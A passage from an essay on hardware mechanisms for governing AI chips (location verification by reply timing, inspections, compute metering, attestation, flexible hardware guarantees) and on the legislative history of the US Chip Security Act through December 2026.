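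Four devices are too few to establish any of this, especially since the conditions came from two of them. Impaired-driving technology would provide a new test if carmakers sold it voluntarily first and its accuracy reached 99.99%. A typical driver would then encounter a mistake about once in ten years instead of once a year. If everyday failures and unfamiliar mandates are the main causes of opposition, opposition should fade, even if people still call the technology a kill switch.

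## How controls on AI chips would work

Controls on AI chips would directly affect few owners, whereas impaired-driving technology would eventually be in nearly every car. In 2023, fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced was a high-end AI chip for data centers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments could therefore regulate these chips with little effect on other computing.

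*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large training runs are detectable because they need buildings full of equipment and a lot of electricity. Computing power is excludable because a company can refuse to sell someone a chip but cannot take back an algorithm it has published. It is also quantifiable because people can count the operations used to train a model.

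The chips are also expensive, and a leading developer may train a model on more than 100,000 of them. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a statement supporting a bill to require location checks, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion to China in 2024, or about $36,000 to $50,000 per chip. Few companies make the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML builds machines that TSMC needs.

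These advantages may not last. China is investing heavily in its own chips, and better algorithms need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. Developers have also trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. The largest models still need huge clusters, so governing AI computing does not yet require total control over computers in general. Ansari reports one skeptic's argument that it does, because AI computing is "just distributed computing", and this argument could become more convincing as scattered training improves.

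### Registries and inspections

The simplest control is a registry, a list of each chip's serial number, owner and approved location. It depends on owners telling the truth, so someone has to check what they report. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks that could begin within about a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls, could carry out the checks itself or accredit private auditors.

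An inspector can visit a data center and compare serial numbers with the registry. Inspecting by video, with the inspector telling an employee where to point the camera, is cheaper but easier to fake. Visits can fail too. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro, a server manufacturer, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme replaced the missing servers with non-working replicas, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that the equipment runs.

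They also suggest having owners send chips in for inspection. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. They expect this to add little to the work data centers already do, since one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips found that about 0.45% needed replacing each year, or nine a year for an owner with 2,000 chips.

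Whether nine requests would be enough depends on how many chips are missing. If the owner has secretly sold half of them, five random requests have a 97% chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.5⁵). If the owner has sold only 5%, nine requests have a 37% chance, and BIS would need about 60 to reach 95%. Return requests are therefore an easy way to catch wholesale smuggling, but using them to find a small leak at one company would disrupt it far more than normal repairs do.

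A registry also omits undeclared chips. International nuclear inspectors concentrated on declared facilities in the 1980s and missed Iraq's secret weapons program. Avellar and Grunewald cite this failure as a reason to combine inspections with other evidence.

### Location verification

Satellite navigation seems the obvious way to track a chip, but its signals often cannot get through a data center's walls and are easy to fake, as Mulligan (2025) explains in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* The leading alternative measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out the method, which in simplified form has three steps:

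1. A server at a known location sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and notes how long the reply took.

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the signal has had at most *t*/2 milliseconds to travel each way, so:

**maximum distance in km = 200 × *t* ÷ 2 = 100*t***

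Suppose a server in Singapore receives a valid reply from a chip after 8 milliseconds. The chip must be within 800 km, so it cannot be in mainland China or on the Chinese island of Hainan, which are both more than 1,500 km away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, so this reply alone would not be enough to enforce a license that covered only Singapore. Replies to servers in several places would narrow the area, because the chip must be within the maximum distance calculated for each server.

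Delay can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not nearer. Congestion, an indirect cable route or a slow computer can all add time, and each extra millisecond widens the circle of possible locations by 100 km. The chip cannot reply early, because it cannot sign a random number before receiving it, and no signal can travel faster than light. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is close. A slow reply proves very little, so an owner who deliberately delayed replies would only fail to show that the chip was where it should be. Mulligan adds that an implausibly wide range of possible locations could itself alert regulators.

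No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, which covers about 300 km per millisecond and is faster than light in fiber. Using that limit, the Singapore circle grows to 1,200 km and still excludes China. But IAPS warns that using the vacuum speed might leave more than half of honest chips unverified. In one of its examples, a chip is in Tokyo and a server is in Osaka, with a one-way time of 4.665 milliseconds. At the fiber speed, the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. At the vacuum speed, the circle grows to 1,400 km and includes Shanghai. A server in Tokyo would solve the problem, so the check works best when many servers are near the chips.

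The timing locates whatever holds the secret key, so if somebody copied the key, another device could answer in the chip's place and the server would measure the distance to the wrong machine. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) treats protecting this key as the main security problem. James Petrie, a chip-security researcher, told Mulligan that Nvidia stores the key on the chip, where it is very small and hard to remove. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* argues that someone with the chip in hand might still be able to extract the key. It proposes identifying chips by characteristics of the hardware instead, a method that re-identified up to 100% of chips in small tests.

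Researchers have demonstrated a basic version of the timing check on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the demonstration used Google's cloud servers, which suggests nobody would need to build a special network.

Companies are interested in tracking chip locations for their own purposes. Reuters reported that Google tracks the AI chips in its own data centers for security. The Decoder reported that Nvidia has developed optional software that estimates a chip's location from reply times. Locating a chip would be much harder if its owner wanted to hide it.

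In 2024 IAPS estimated that a few dozen servers would be enough and that the whole system would cost less than $1 million over several years. Later estimates call for 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The highest of these figures is about the price of 350 smuggled chips.

The location check has two large gaps. It cannot find a chip that is switched off in a warehouse or on a ship, so smugglers may have weeks before anyone notices. It also cannot show who is using a chip over the internet, so a company in China could rent one in Malaysia without its location changing.

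### Metering of computation

A meter would report how many calculations a chip had performed. The European Union's AI Act already uses such totals, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. But developers report the figure themselves, and Ansari found no independent technical check on it in the EU, the United States or Britain.

An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format that developers commonly use for training. If a training run achieves 40% of that, reaching 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for 29 days.

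Cloud companies could already estimate how much computing each customer uses, because they record chip-hours for billing. Software can also recognize AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, and has done so with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. However, nobody has systematically tested this software against customers who disguise their work, and billing records do not cover companies that own their chips.

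A meter inside the chip would cover those companies too. Ansari compares three designs:

- **Many small security blocks:** Each block controls an essential part of the chip and counts down an allowance. Even 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use only 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that blocks this small leave enough room to protect them from attack.
- **One separate processor:** A protected processor beside the AI chip watches everything that goes in and out. It is easier to shield, but it creates a single point of failure and might slow the chip down.
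- **Existing counters:** The H100 already counts operations to help engineers find faults. Adapting these counters would be cheapest, but they offer the least protection against a dishonest owner.

Ansari rates on-chip metering as needing research and development. He cites one estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to fully develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them.

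A meter can also limit use if the chip needs a new license to continue. In one proposal, a chip whose license expired would drop to 1% of its normal performance. This is effectively a kill switch, whereas a location check cannot slow or stop a chip.

Even an accurate meter would be a poor measure of danger, because the same number of operations could go into a climate simulation or a weapons program. Adapting an existing model to a new purpose typically takes less than 1% of the computing power used to train it originally, so a meter might barely register the step that made a model dangerous. As algorithms improve, a fixed limit will also allow more capable models. A regulator would have to keep lowering the limit, and more harmless work would then exceed it.

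### Attested claims about a training run

Attestation would let a developer prove more than a total. A chip uses its secret key to sign a statement about itself, such as which software it is running. Developers could use signed records to show an outsider how they trained a model without publishing the model. Ansari describes proposals that would work roughly like this:

1. During training, the chips regularly save snapshots of the model.
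2. They send the verifier a hash of each snapshot, a short number calculated from it. This commits the developer to the snapshot without revealing it.
3. The verifier later chooses a few stretches of the training run at random.
4. A data center that both sides trust repeats those stretches, using the developer's snapshots and data, and checks that each snapshot leads to the next.

This would show that the declared training run took place, but not that the developer did nothing else, so the verifier would also have to account for the rest of the chips' time. Suppose a data center has 10,000 H100s, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the verifier can confirm what happened in 90% of those hours, the other 720,000 are about a tenth of what a 10²⁵-operation run needs. After ten months at that rate, the unexplained hours would be enough for a complete run. A limit on training would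 therefore require either very thorough records or a large margin for error.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares features built into chips with devices that inspectors could attach to them. Built-in features could give the clearest view of what a chip is doing, but buyers might have to replace chips that were not secure enough. Engineers could add some devices, such as network taps and power sensors, to existing chips. These devices may need a separate trusted cluster to analyze what they record.

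*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a tap that would use passive splitters to copy the light passing through a cluster's cables, so neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other. The tap is still only a design, though a demonstration device is expected to cost about as much as employing a small team.

Some of the technology needed for attestation inside chips is already on sale. NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* explains how to attest several chips of the H100's generation together, and Intel lists the same function for the H100 and B200. Ansari and earlier papers had said that the relevant Nvidia security features did not yet work across several chips. Attesting the chips in a server is still far easier than proving what tens of thousands of them did over several months.

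Baker and colleagues acknowledge the more basic problem that a verified rule may be the wrong rule. A government might know for certain that a model had passed a safety test and still not know whether the test measured the danger it cared about.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious proposal would combine all these functions in one device and let people change its rules later. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call it a flexHEG. It has two main parts:

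- **A guarantee processor** sits between the AI chip and everything outside it. It can inspect the data and instructions that pass through, encrypt them and sign claims about them. It can also block work that breaks a rule.
- **A tamper-resistant enclosure** surrounds both processors and the chip's memory. If someone tries to open it, a separate system erases the secret keys. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

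The guarantee processors in a cluster could combine their records into one claim, for example that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing the exact number. They could also confirm the result of a safety test while keeping the model private, or encrypt a model so that only approved devices could run it. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source so that rival governments could examine it.

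The owner of a flexHEG could use it only to prove things to customers or regulators, without having it enforce any rules. If it does enforce rules, anyone from the owner to a quorum of states could set them, much as different keyholders could control the lock on the DNA machine.

Updates make the choice of keyholder especially important. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor might stop the chip unless the owner installed new firmware regularly, perhaps every three months. This would keep security current and let the rules adapt to new risks. But if a quorum of rival states had to approve each update and could not agree, everyone's chips might stop within three months. Letting the old rules continue during a dispute would avoid that, but any group of states large enough to block a quorum could then block changes to rules that suited it.

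The paper expresses confidence that some version is technically feasible, though early ones may have weaker security and simpler rules. It also moves away from an earlier vision in which chips would check compliance automatically, partly because governments would see this as violating their sovereignty.

### Why the readiness ratings disagree

Papers that assess these mechanisms sometimes disagree about how close the same one is to being ready.

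| Mechanism | Scher and Thiergart | Ansari | Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | Possible immediately | Deployable now | Established |
| Location checks by delay | Probably need chips that resist tampering better | Near-term as software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research | About one year |
| Limits on connections between chips | Minor changes to existing technology | Near-term outside the chip; speculative inside it | Not rated |
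| Flexible guarantees | One version in under two years | Need research | Not rated |

Much of the disagreement over location checks is about whom the check has to stop. Scher and Thiergart imagine the United States and China verifying each other's compliance, so their mechanism must withstand a government with excellent laboratories. Avellar and Grunewald mostly want to make smuggling more expensive, which a check could do by catching careless smugglers, even if a determined government could defeat it. The one-year estimate is for this easier problem, not for verifying a treaty.

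Estimates of how soon flexible guarantees could be ready are harder to reconcile. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that developers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. In April 2026, Ansari still classed the idea as a plausible technology without a working prototype. The two-year estimate now looks optimistic, though it may have assumed more money and effort than the project received.

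The ratings for limits on connections partly describe different things. Scher and Thiergart would let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. The group could then answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a larger training run. Inspectors could monitor such a limit from outside, which is much easier than building it into every chip. Ansari also doubts the long-term value of such limits, because new training methods need far less communication.

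### Security when the owner has the chip

Many chip controls have to enforce a rule against the chip's owner, who may have years alone with the device, whereas most computer security protects an owner from outsiders. The H100's security features were designed to keep cloud customers' work private. A RAND report that Ansari quotes found that they do not protect the chip's own operation from physical attack.

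Several problems remain unsolved. Engineers need to keep keys secret from someone who can examine the chip in a laboratory, and to build enclosures that reliably detect intrusion. Baker and colleagues add the problem of confirming that a finished chip matches its published design. A flaw inserted at the factory could affect every chip in a production run. Privacy is also a problem, because the detailed records that make a claim convincing can expose trade secrets.

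Ansari argues that chips do not have to be tamper-proof. For companies and criminal groups, breaking the control only has to cost more than complying with it. A government could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but doing the same to thousands would be extremely laborious and would leave traces. He therefore recommends hardware that shows evidence of tampering, like that used in nuclear safeguards. The controls would still depend on inspectors visiting and examining a sample of chips.

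New hardware also takes time to spread, though AI chips should turn over much faster than guns. Suppose the world's AI computing capacity doubles every year and every new chip includes a secure mechanism. After three years, chips without it would provide only an eighth of the total. But together, those older chips could still train any model that was possible at the start.

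## The politics of chip tracking, from AI safety to smuggling

Much of the research on chip controls came from people who worried about what advanced AI might do. Of these controls, the location check has come closest to becoming American law, and its supporters in Congress have argued for it almost entirely as a way to catch smugglers. In the first week of December 2026, congressional leaders were preparing to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill. The act would require location checks or an equivalent.

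### What researchers wanted from the chips

The stated purposes of Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an influential early proposal named after a language model, were to help governments enforce any rules on AI development within their own borders and to help countries check that others were keeping to a future agreement. Chips would save snapshots during training for inspectors to check, as in the proposals Ansari describes. To support the rules on training, governments would also track chips from the factory onward, because a developer with a secret stock could train a model that no inspector would see.

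Many later papers kept that aim, including Scher and Thiergart's work on verifying a treaty. But the same circle of researchers also took an early interest in smuggling. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and a year later Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald published *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*. IAPS's 2024 study of location checks was largely about enforcing export controls. The bill's supporters took up this second purpose, which researchers had already proposed, and dropped the first.

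For some people, the safety and anti-smuggling purposes of chip tracking are hard to separate. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that states should track AI chips much as they track nuclear material, so that rogue actors cannot build dangerous systems. Someone who believes this can sincerely campaign against chip smuggling.

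The center's political affiliate, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (CAIS Action Fund), endorsed the bill because smuggled chips were powering Chinese missile simulations and the surveillance of Uyghurs. Its longer defense of the bill answers seven objections about backdoors, privacy, feasibility and trade. Neither the endorsement nor the defense mentions losing control of AI, although the center is best known for a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

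### The bill of May 2025

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, described his plan in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). He wanted the Commerce Department to write rules that would require tracking of exported chips and prevent chips from booting if they were not properly licensed. He also gave a reason close to the researchers' own, warning that China might use large arrays of chips to design weapons or to work on artificial general intelligence, which he called "as immediate as nuclear technology".

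Three days later, on May 8, Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Senate version of the bill. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version with Foster on May 15. It had eight original sponsors, four from each party. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a hawkish foreign-policy think tank, backed the bill because it would make export controls more effective. The smuggling argument had led both China hawks and an AI safety group to support the same bill.

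Cotton's version, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), left out the boot lock but required tracking. Within 180 days, Commerce would have to require location verification for advanced AI chips before anyone exported them or transferred them abroad. License holders would have to report credible information that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user, or that someone had tampered with it.

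The bill also ordered Commerce to work with the Defense Department on a study of further mechanisms, due within a year. It had to cover:

- ways to prevent tampering
- ways to verify a chip's workload, meaning what it is computing
- ways to "modify the functionality" of chips that someone had acquired illicitly
- any other method that Commerce considered appropriate for preventing unauthorized use

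If Commerce judged any of these mechanisms appropriate, it would have to require them within two more years. It could bring back Foster's boot lock as a way to modify smuggled chips, and something like Shavit's checks on training as workload verification, without another vote in Congress.

The bill's opening statements of purpose cover American competitiveness, help for allies and compliance with export law, but do not mention AI accidents or dangerous models. The bill also applies only to chips that leave the United States or move around abroad. An American company could train any model at home without being affected, whereas Shavit's rules would have applied equally to American and Chinese companies.

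The location check is well suited to a short-staffed agency trying to catch smugglers. Tim Fist told Reuters that BIS, the export-control agency, had no idea which chips to investigate first. If a country has imported 100,000 chips and smugglers have taken 2,000 of them, an inspector who picks chips at random will choose a missing one about once in 50 tries. If location checks confirm that 90,000 chips are where they should be, the missing ones are all among the remaining 10,000, and the inspector's chance rises to one in five.

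### How the requirements shrank

The House sponsors soon began revising the text to attach it to a defense bill. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated July 15, doubled the deadline for the first requirement to one year and added a clause about kill switches. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), dated August 29, was a cleaner version. The bill did not become law that year. Huizenga offered another version in June 2026, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

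| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House draft, August 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year, after an initial study |
| What could satisfy it | A mechanism for location verification | Timed replies, on-site audits or company certifications, among others | Much the same, and Commerce may vary it by region and company |
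| Does the later study name workload checks and altering smuggled chips? | Yes | No | No |
| Does it cover "any other method"? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Further mechanisms after the study | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce must require those it identifies | Commerce may require them |
| Kill switches | Not mentioned | The law does not require them | The law does not direct Commerce to require them |
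| Waiver | None | With 7 days' notice to Congress | With 30 days' notice to Congress |

Most surprisingly, the later versions made the device optional by letting Commerce accept periodic audits of data centers instead. CAIS Action Fund presents this flexibility as an answer to companies whose data centers have no outside network connection and so cannot reply to a distant server. That is a good reason to allow audits in some places, but the text lets Commerce allow them everywhere.

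*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) is a post by Laiba Rehman on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a company could know when inspectors are coming and borrow chips or hide evidence. Rehman has no legal background, but the point is sound, and Avellar and Grunewald's proposal for random requests at short notice would address it.

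Rehman also complains that some of the deadlines extend past the point when, on Rehman's "AI timelines", AI will become transformative. If the June 2026 version became law at the end of this year, the first requirement could come as late as December 2027, and further mechanisms as late as the end of 2030. At the rate CAIS Action Fund cites for 2024, 140,000 smuggled chips a year, the extra six months before the first requirement would let through about 70,000 more chips, if tracking would have stopped them all.

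The verification requirement also changed. The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, required a mechanism that could reliably verify whether a chip had been diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable". Huizenga's June amendment required one only as far as it was consistent with recommendations that the Commerce Department itself would make, so a reluctant department could weaken the rule by recommending little.

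### Two ways to read the study

The surviving study lets supporters and opponents honestly describe the bill in opposite ways. Supporters see it as routine upkeep, since smugglers will adapt to the first location checks and Commerce will need better ones. Senator Tom Cotton's office advertised the original study, along with the requirements that would follow over the next few years.

An opponent can point to the same provision as permission for a kill switch. The later versions no longer tell Commerce to examine ways of altering smuggled chips, but "any other method" for preventing unauthorized use is broad enough to include them. The shift from AI safety to smuggling may also have made a kill switch more attractive, because disabling stolen chips is an obvious way to defeat smugglers, while a treaty inspector mainly needs to know what a chip is doing.

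CAIS Action Fund replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. This overstates the text. The clause the group relies on provides that nothing in the bill requires Commerce to demand a mechanism that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", but it does not prohibit such mechanisms. A court might treat the clause as a sign that Congress did not want kill switches, though the bill could easily have included a flat ban.

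The fund also overstates how well the bill protects privacy. It describes a system in which companies hold the location data and notify the government only if they find credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Commerce might run it that way, but every version in the table also lets Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply the information. The fund's comparison with the Clipper chip is more convincing, since a location check could work through software and would not give anyone access to a customer's data.

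Volokh's test is whether a first step makes later ones easier, and tracking meets it only in part. Tracking would provide a register of chips and a legal route to further requirements, both of which would help anyone who wants more control. It would not provide a working way to disable chips. Foster told Reuters that preventing chips from booting would be technically harder than locating them, and the June 2026 text states that it does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. The fear of a kill switch was well founded in May 2025, when Commerce had to study something very like one and require it if appropriate. There is less reason for it now that the study no longer names the idea and Commerce need not act on the results.

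### Beijing summons Nvidia

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The Trump administration had blocked sales of the H20 in April and agreed to allow them again only two weeks before the summons. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking, and statements by American AI experts that the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either function.

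Foster had told Reuters that much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts had agreed. This supported the argument in Washington that the bill was practical and would cost little. But it was also awkward for the bill's supporters, because in Beijing it sounded like an admission that the chips could already be used to monitor their owners.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, responded on August 5 in a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He compared a chip with a built-in kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He was assuring China that the chips held no secret controls while urging American policymakers not to demand any. A week later, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers, which probably made his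 assurance harder to believe.

The sponsors removed the kill switch from the bill before the summons and Nvidia's post, so neither could have caused the change. The draft with the new clause is from July 15, more than two weeks before the summons. The sponsors had evidently anticipated the objection or already heard it from industry.

Chinese authorities went on to discourage companies from buying the H20. They also wanted Chinese companies to use Chinese chips, and the talk of backdoors may have been mostly a convenient reason. By July 2026 the Chinese embassy was making a different complaint. Its spokesperson, Liu Chang, objected to "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains and called on the United States to respect free trade (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

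Whether this backfired depends on which original purpose of chip tracking one considers. Americans who want to keep advanced chips out of China lost nothing when the Chinese government turned some away. But a treaty on AI training would need Chinese chips to carry mechanisms that both governments trusted. The summons gave Chinese officials a public reason to treat such mechanisms as American espionage, and discouraging purchases of Nvidia's chips increased demand for Chinese ones, which American rules cannot reach. It is impossible to tell how much this damaged the prospects for a treaty, which were already poor.

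### How Nvidia came to require tracking

In May 2025, according to Reuters, Nvidia had publicly claimed that it could not track its products after selling them. By December it had developed the optional location software that The Decoder described. The two positions can both be true, because a company can lack a tracking system and then build one. Reber had also allowed for this kind of software. CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as maintaining that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors".

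The wider industry was still objecting in March 2026, when the House committee took up the bill. In a letter discussed by CAIS Action Fund, technology and semiconductor trade associations argued that the technology was untested and needed years of further review. They wanted it validated "at a global deployment scale" before any mandate. The fund calls this a catch-22, since nobody can validate a system at global scale without deploying it. It also notes that Nvidia itself had called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop".

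The associations had a point about scale, though. A demonstration on a few H100s can show that chip tracking is feasible, but not that it is ready, because it does not show how often a million chips on congested networks would fail to prove their location. A trial in two or three countries would have answered that question, and would have been a better compromise than a quick mandate or years of review.

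The committee voted 42 to 0 for the bill despite the objections, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

In November 2026 Foster said Nvidia had privately told him that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. This was embarrassing for an industry that still opposed the bill, but it added little to Nvidia's public admission that the technology was feasible. By then the dispute had moved from whether companies could track chips to whether the government should require it.

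On November 30, Nvidia went much further. It will require its neocloud customers outside the United States (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips) to adopt Fleet Intelligence, software that can track processors for US government audits, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

This differs substantially from software that the user controls. A foreign cloud company that depends on Nvidia's chips has little choice but to accept it, even though the company had no vote on the policy and has no obvious court in which to contest a mistake. The function is at least public, so it does not fit Beijing's 2025 accusation of a hidden backdoor. But the manufacturer now decides who must be trackable, and the auditors work for one government.

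### Megaspeed and the defense bill

Nvidia announced the requirement during a scandal. The Commerce Department had opened an inquiry in 2024 into Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company it suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* separates what officials have confirmed from what unnamed sources allege. The Commerce and Justice Departments confirmed in a joint statement on November 17, 2026, that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation. They have announced no charges. Scripps News' *Company linked to Nvidia CEO affair pledges cooperation* (2026) reports that Megaspeed promised to cooperate.

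The case became front-page news in November because of reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had a secret relationship with a woman whom American officials suspected of spying for China. Most of the details come from unnamed officials. Another allegation matters more for the bill. An unnamed Commerce official said that Nvidia's general counsel emailed the department's investigators about the Megaspeed case in August 2025, claiming permission from Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler. The investigators declined to meet, and Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026) reports that House Democrats wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on November 19 to ask what influence Nvidia had on the investigation.

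If the suspicion about Megaspeed is correct, it is the kind of case tracking suits best. Timed replies could have quickly shown whether most of the chips were still in the data centers the company had declared, instead of leaving investigators to work on the question for two years. But they would not have shown whether customers in China were renting the chips over the internet.

The allegations also expose a weakness in the bill, which lets Commerce choose the mechanism, decide on later ones and waive the requirements. Members of Congress are investigating whether the largest chip company influenced that department. A fixed rule would have been less flexible but harder for companies to change through lobbying.

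Opponents were still trying to keep chip measures out of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) that month. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argued that the bill should not include provisions that would harm the AI chip industry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no more limits, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

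Huang agreed to appear before Congress after committee leaders threatened to subpoena him, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's Huang heads to Congress as spy scandal raises security questions* (2026). He testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 and, Faisal reports, acknowledged that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China.

The committee's chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, backed the chip bills for the first time that day, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal adds that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed. Two other bills would join the Chip Security Act in the package. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict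 sales and servicing of chipmaking machines.

As of December 4, leaders had not released the final text of the defense bill, and both chambers still had to pass it. The Chip Security Act will expire with this Congress in early January unless it becomes law first. But Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

### What moved the bill

The scandal cannot explain most of the bill's progress. The committee's 42–0 vote came more than seven months before the story broke. Chow reports that in mid-July 2026 senators were already set to add all three bills to their version of the defense bill.

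A chip bill with broad support can still fail in the closing negotiations. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove a related measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's defense bill. By December 2026 the company was poorly placed to do this again, which may well explain the last step. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was explaining himself to the committee whose chairman had to sign off. At the hearing, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana accused Nvidia of having spent $5 million lobbying against his bill before claiming to support it. Huang said he did not recall the comment.

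Nvidia also had less reason to fight, because it had less Chinese business to protect. China accounted for $17 billion, or 13%, of its revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. By late 2026 the company was telling investors to expect nothing from China, though it had earned $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter from less advanced chips. Many lawmakers were also reacting to the administration, which had loosened controls by allowing sales of the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20. Scott may have had reasons unrelated to Huang or Megaspeed.

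The technical appeal of chip tracking seems to have mattered least. Nvidia's software made it hard to argue that tracking was impossible, and the softer text made it easier for doubtful members to vote yes. But the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, which rely on conventional bans and licensing rules, reached the defense bill at the same time as the Chip Security Act. If Congress had been looking for a technical way to avoid a hard choice about China, it would have had little reason to take up the bans too.

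The justification is the best remaining explanation for the bill's support. Concern about China attracted sponsors from both parties within days, long before the scandal and before Nvidia had any software to show. Elizabeth Warren, a progressive Democrat who agrees with Banks about little else, told the hearing that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". But no one introduced the same bill with AI safety as its stated purpose, so whether it would have failed is unknown. A version that applied to American data centers would have faced far more opposition from American companies, whatever its stated purpose.

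### Whether this still avoids legislation

The Chip Security Act is an odd example of avoiding legislation because it is itself a bill before Congress. It would help enforce export controls that the United States already has, so it is closer to the breath analyzer than to a smart gun that nobody has to buy.

The original bargain partly offered tracking as a substitute for a stricter export law. Cotton's text suggested that better detection of smuggling would allow "increased flexibility in export controls", with larger shipments to more countries. CAIS Action Fund similarly argues that the government must otherwise choose between blocking exports to risky regions and tolerating smuggling, and that verification "breaks this deadlock". Congress now seems likely to adopt both tracking and a stricter law, much as it enacted both the indecency ban and the encouragement of filters in 1996. The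 two can coexist, since allies might still receive more chips while China receives fewer, but the bill only asks Commerce to recommend such flexibility.

Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds is a better example of a technical substitute. It needs no vote and would achieve part of what the bill is meant to do, and Nvidia may have hoped it would make the bill look unnecessary. If the defense bill passes, the same software may become a way to comply with it.

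AI safety advocates have avoided the argument over AI risk by finding a coalition that wanted to know where chips were and did not need to agree on why advanced AI might be dangerous. Relying on this coalition narrowed the legislation. The bill of May 2025 included workload verification, the item closest to Shavit's proposal, but it was gone from the drafts by that August. The June 2026 amendment adds that nothing in it applies to chips in the United States, where the companies building the most capable models have much of their computing power.

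## What the cases imply for AI safety advocacy

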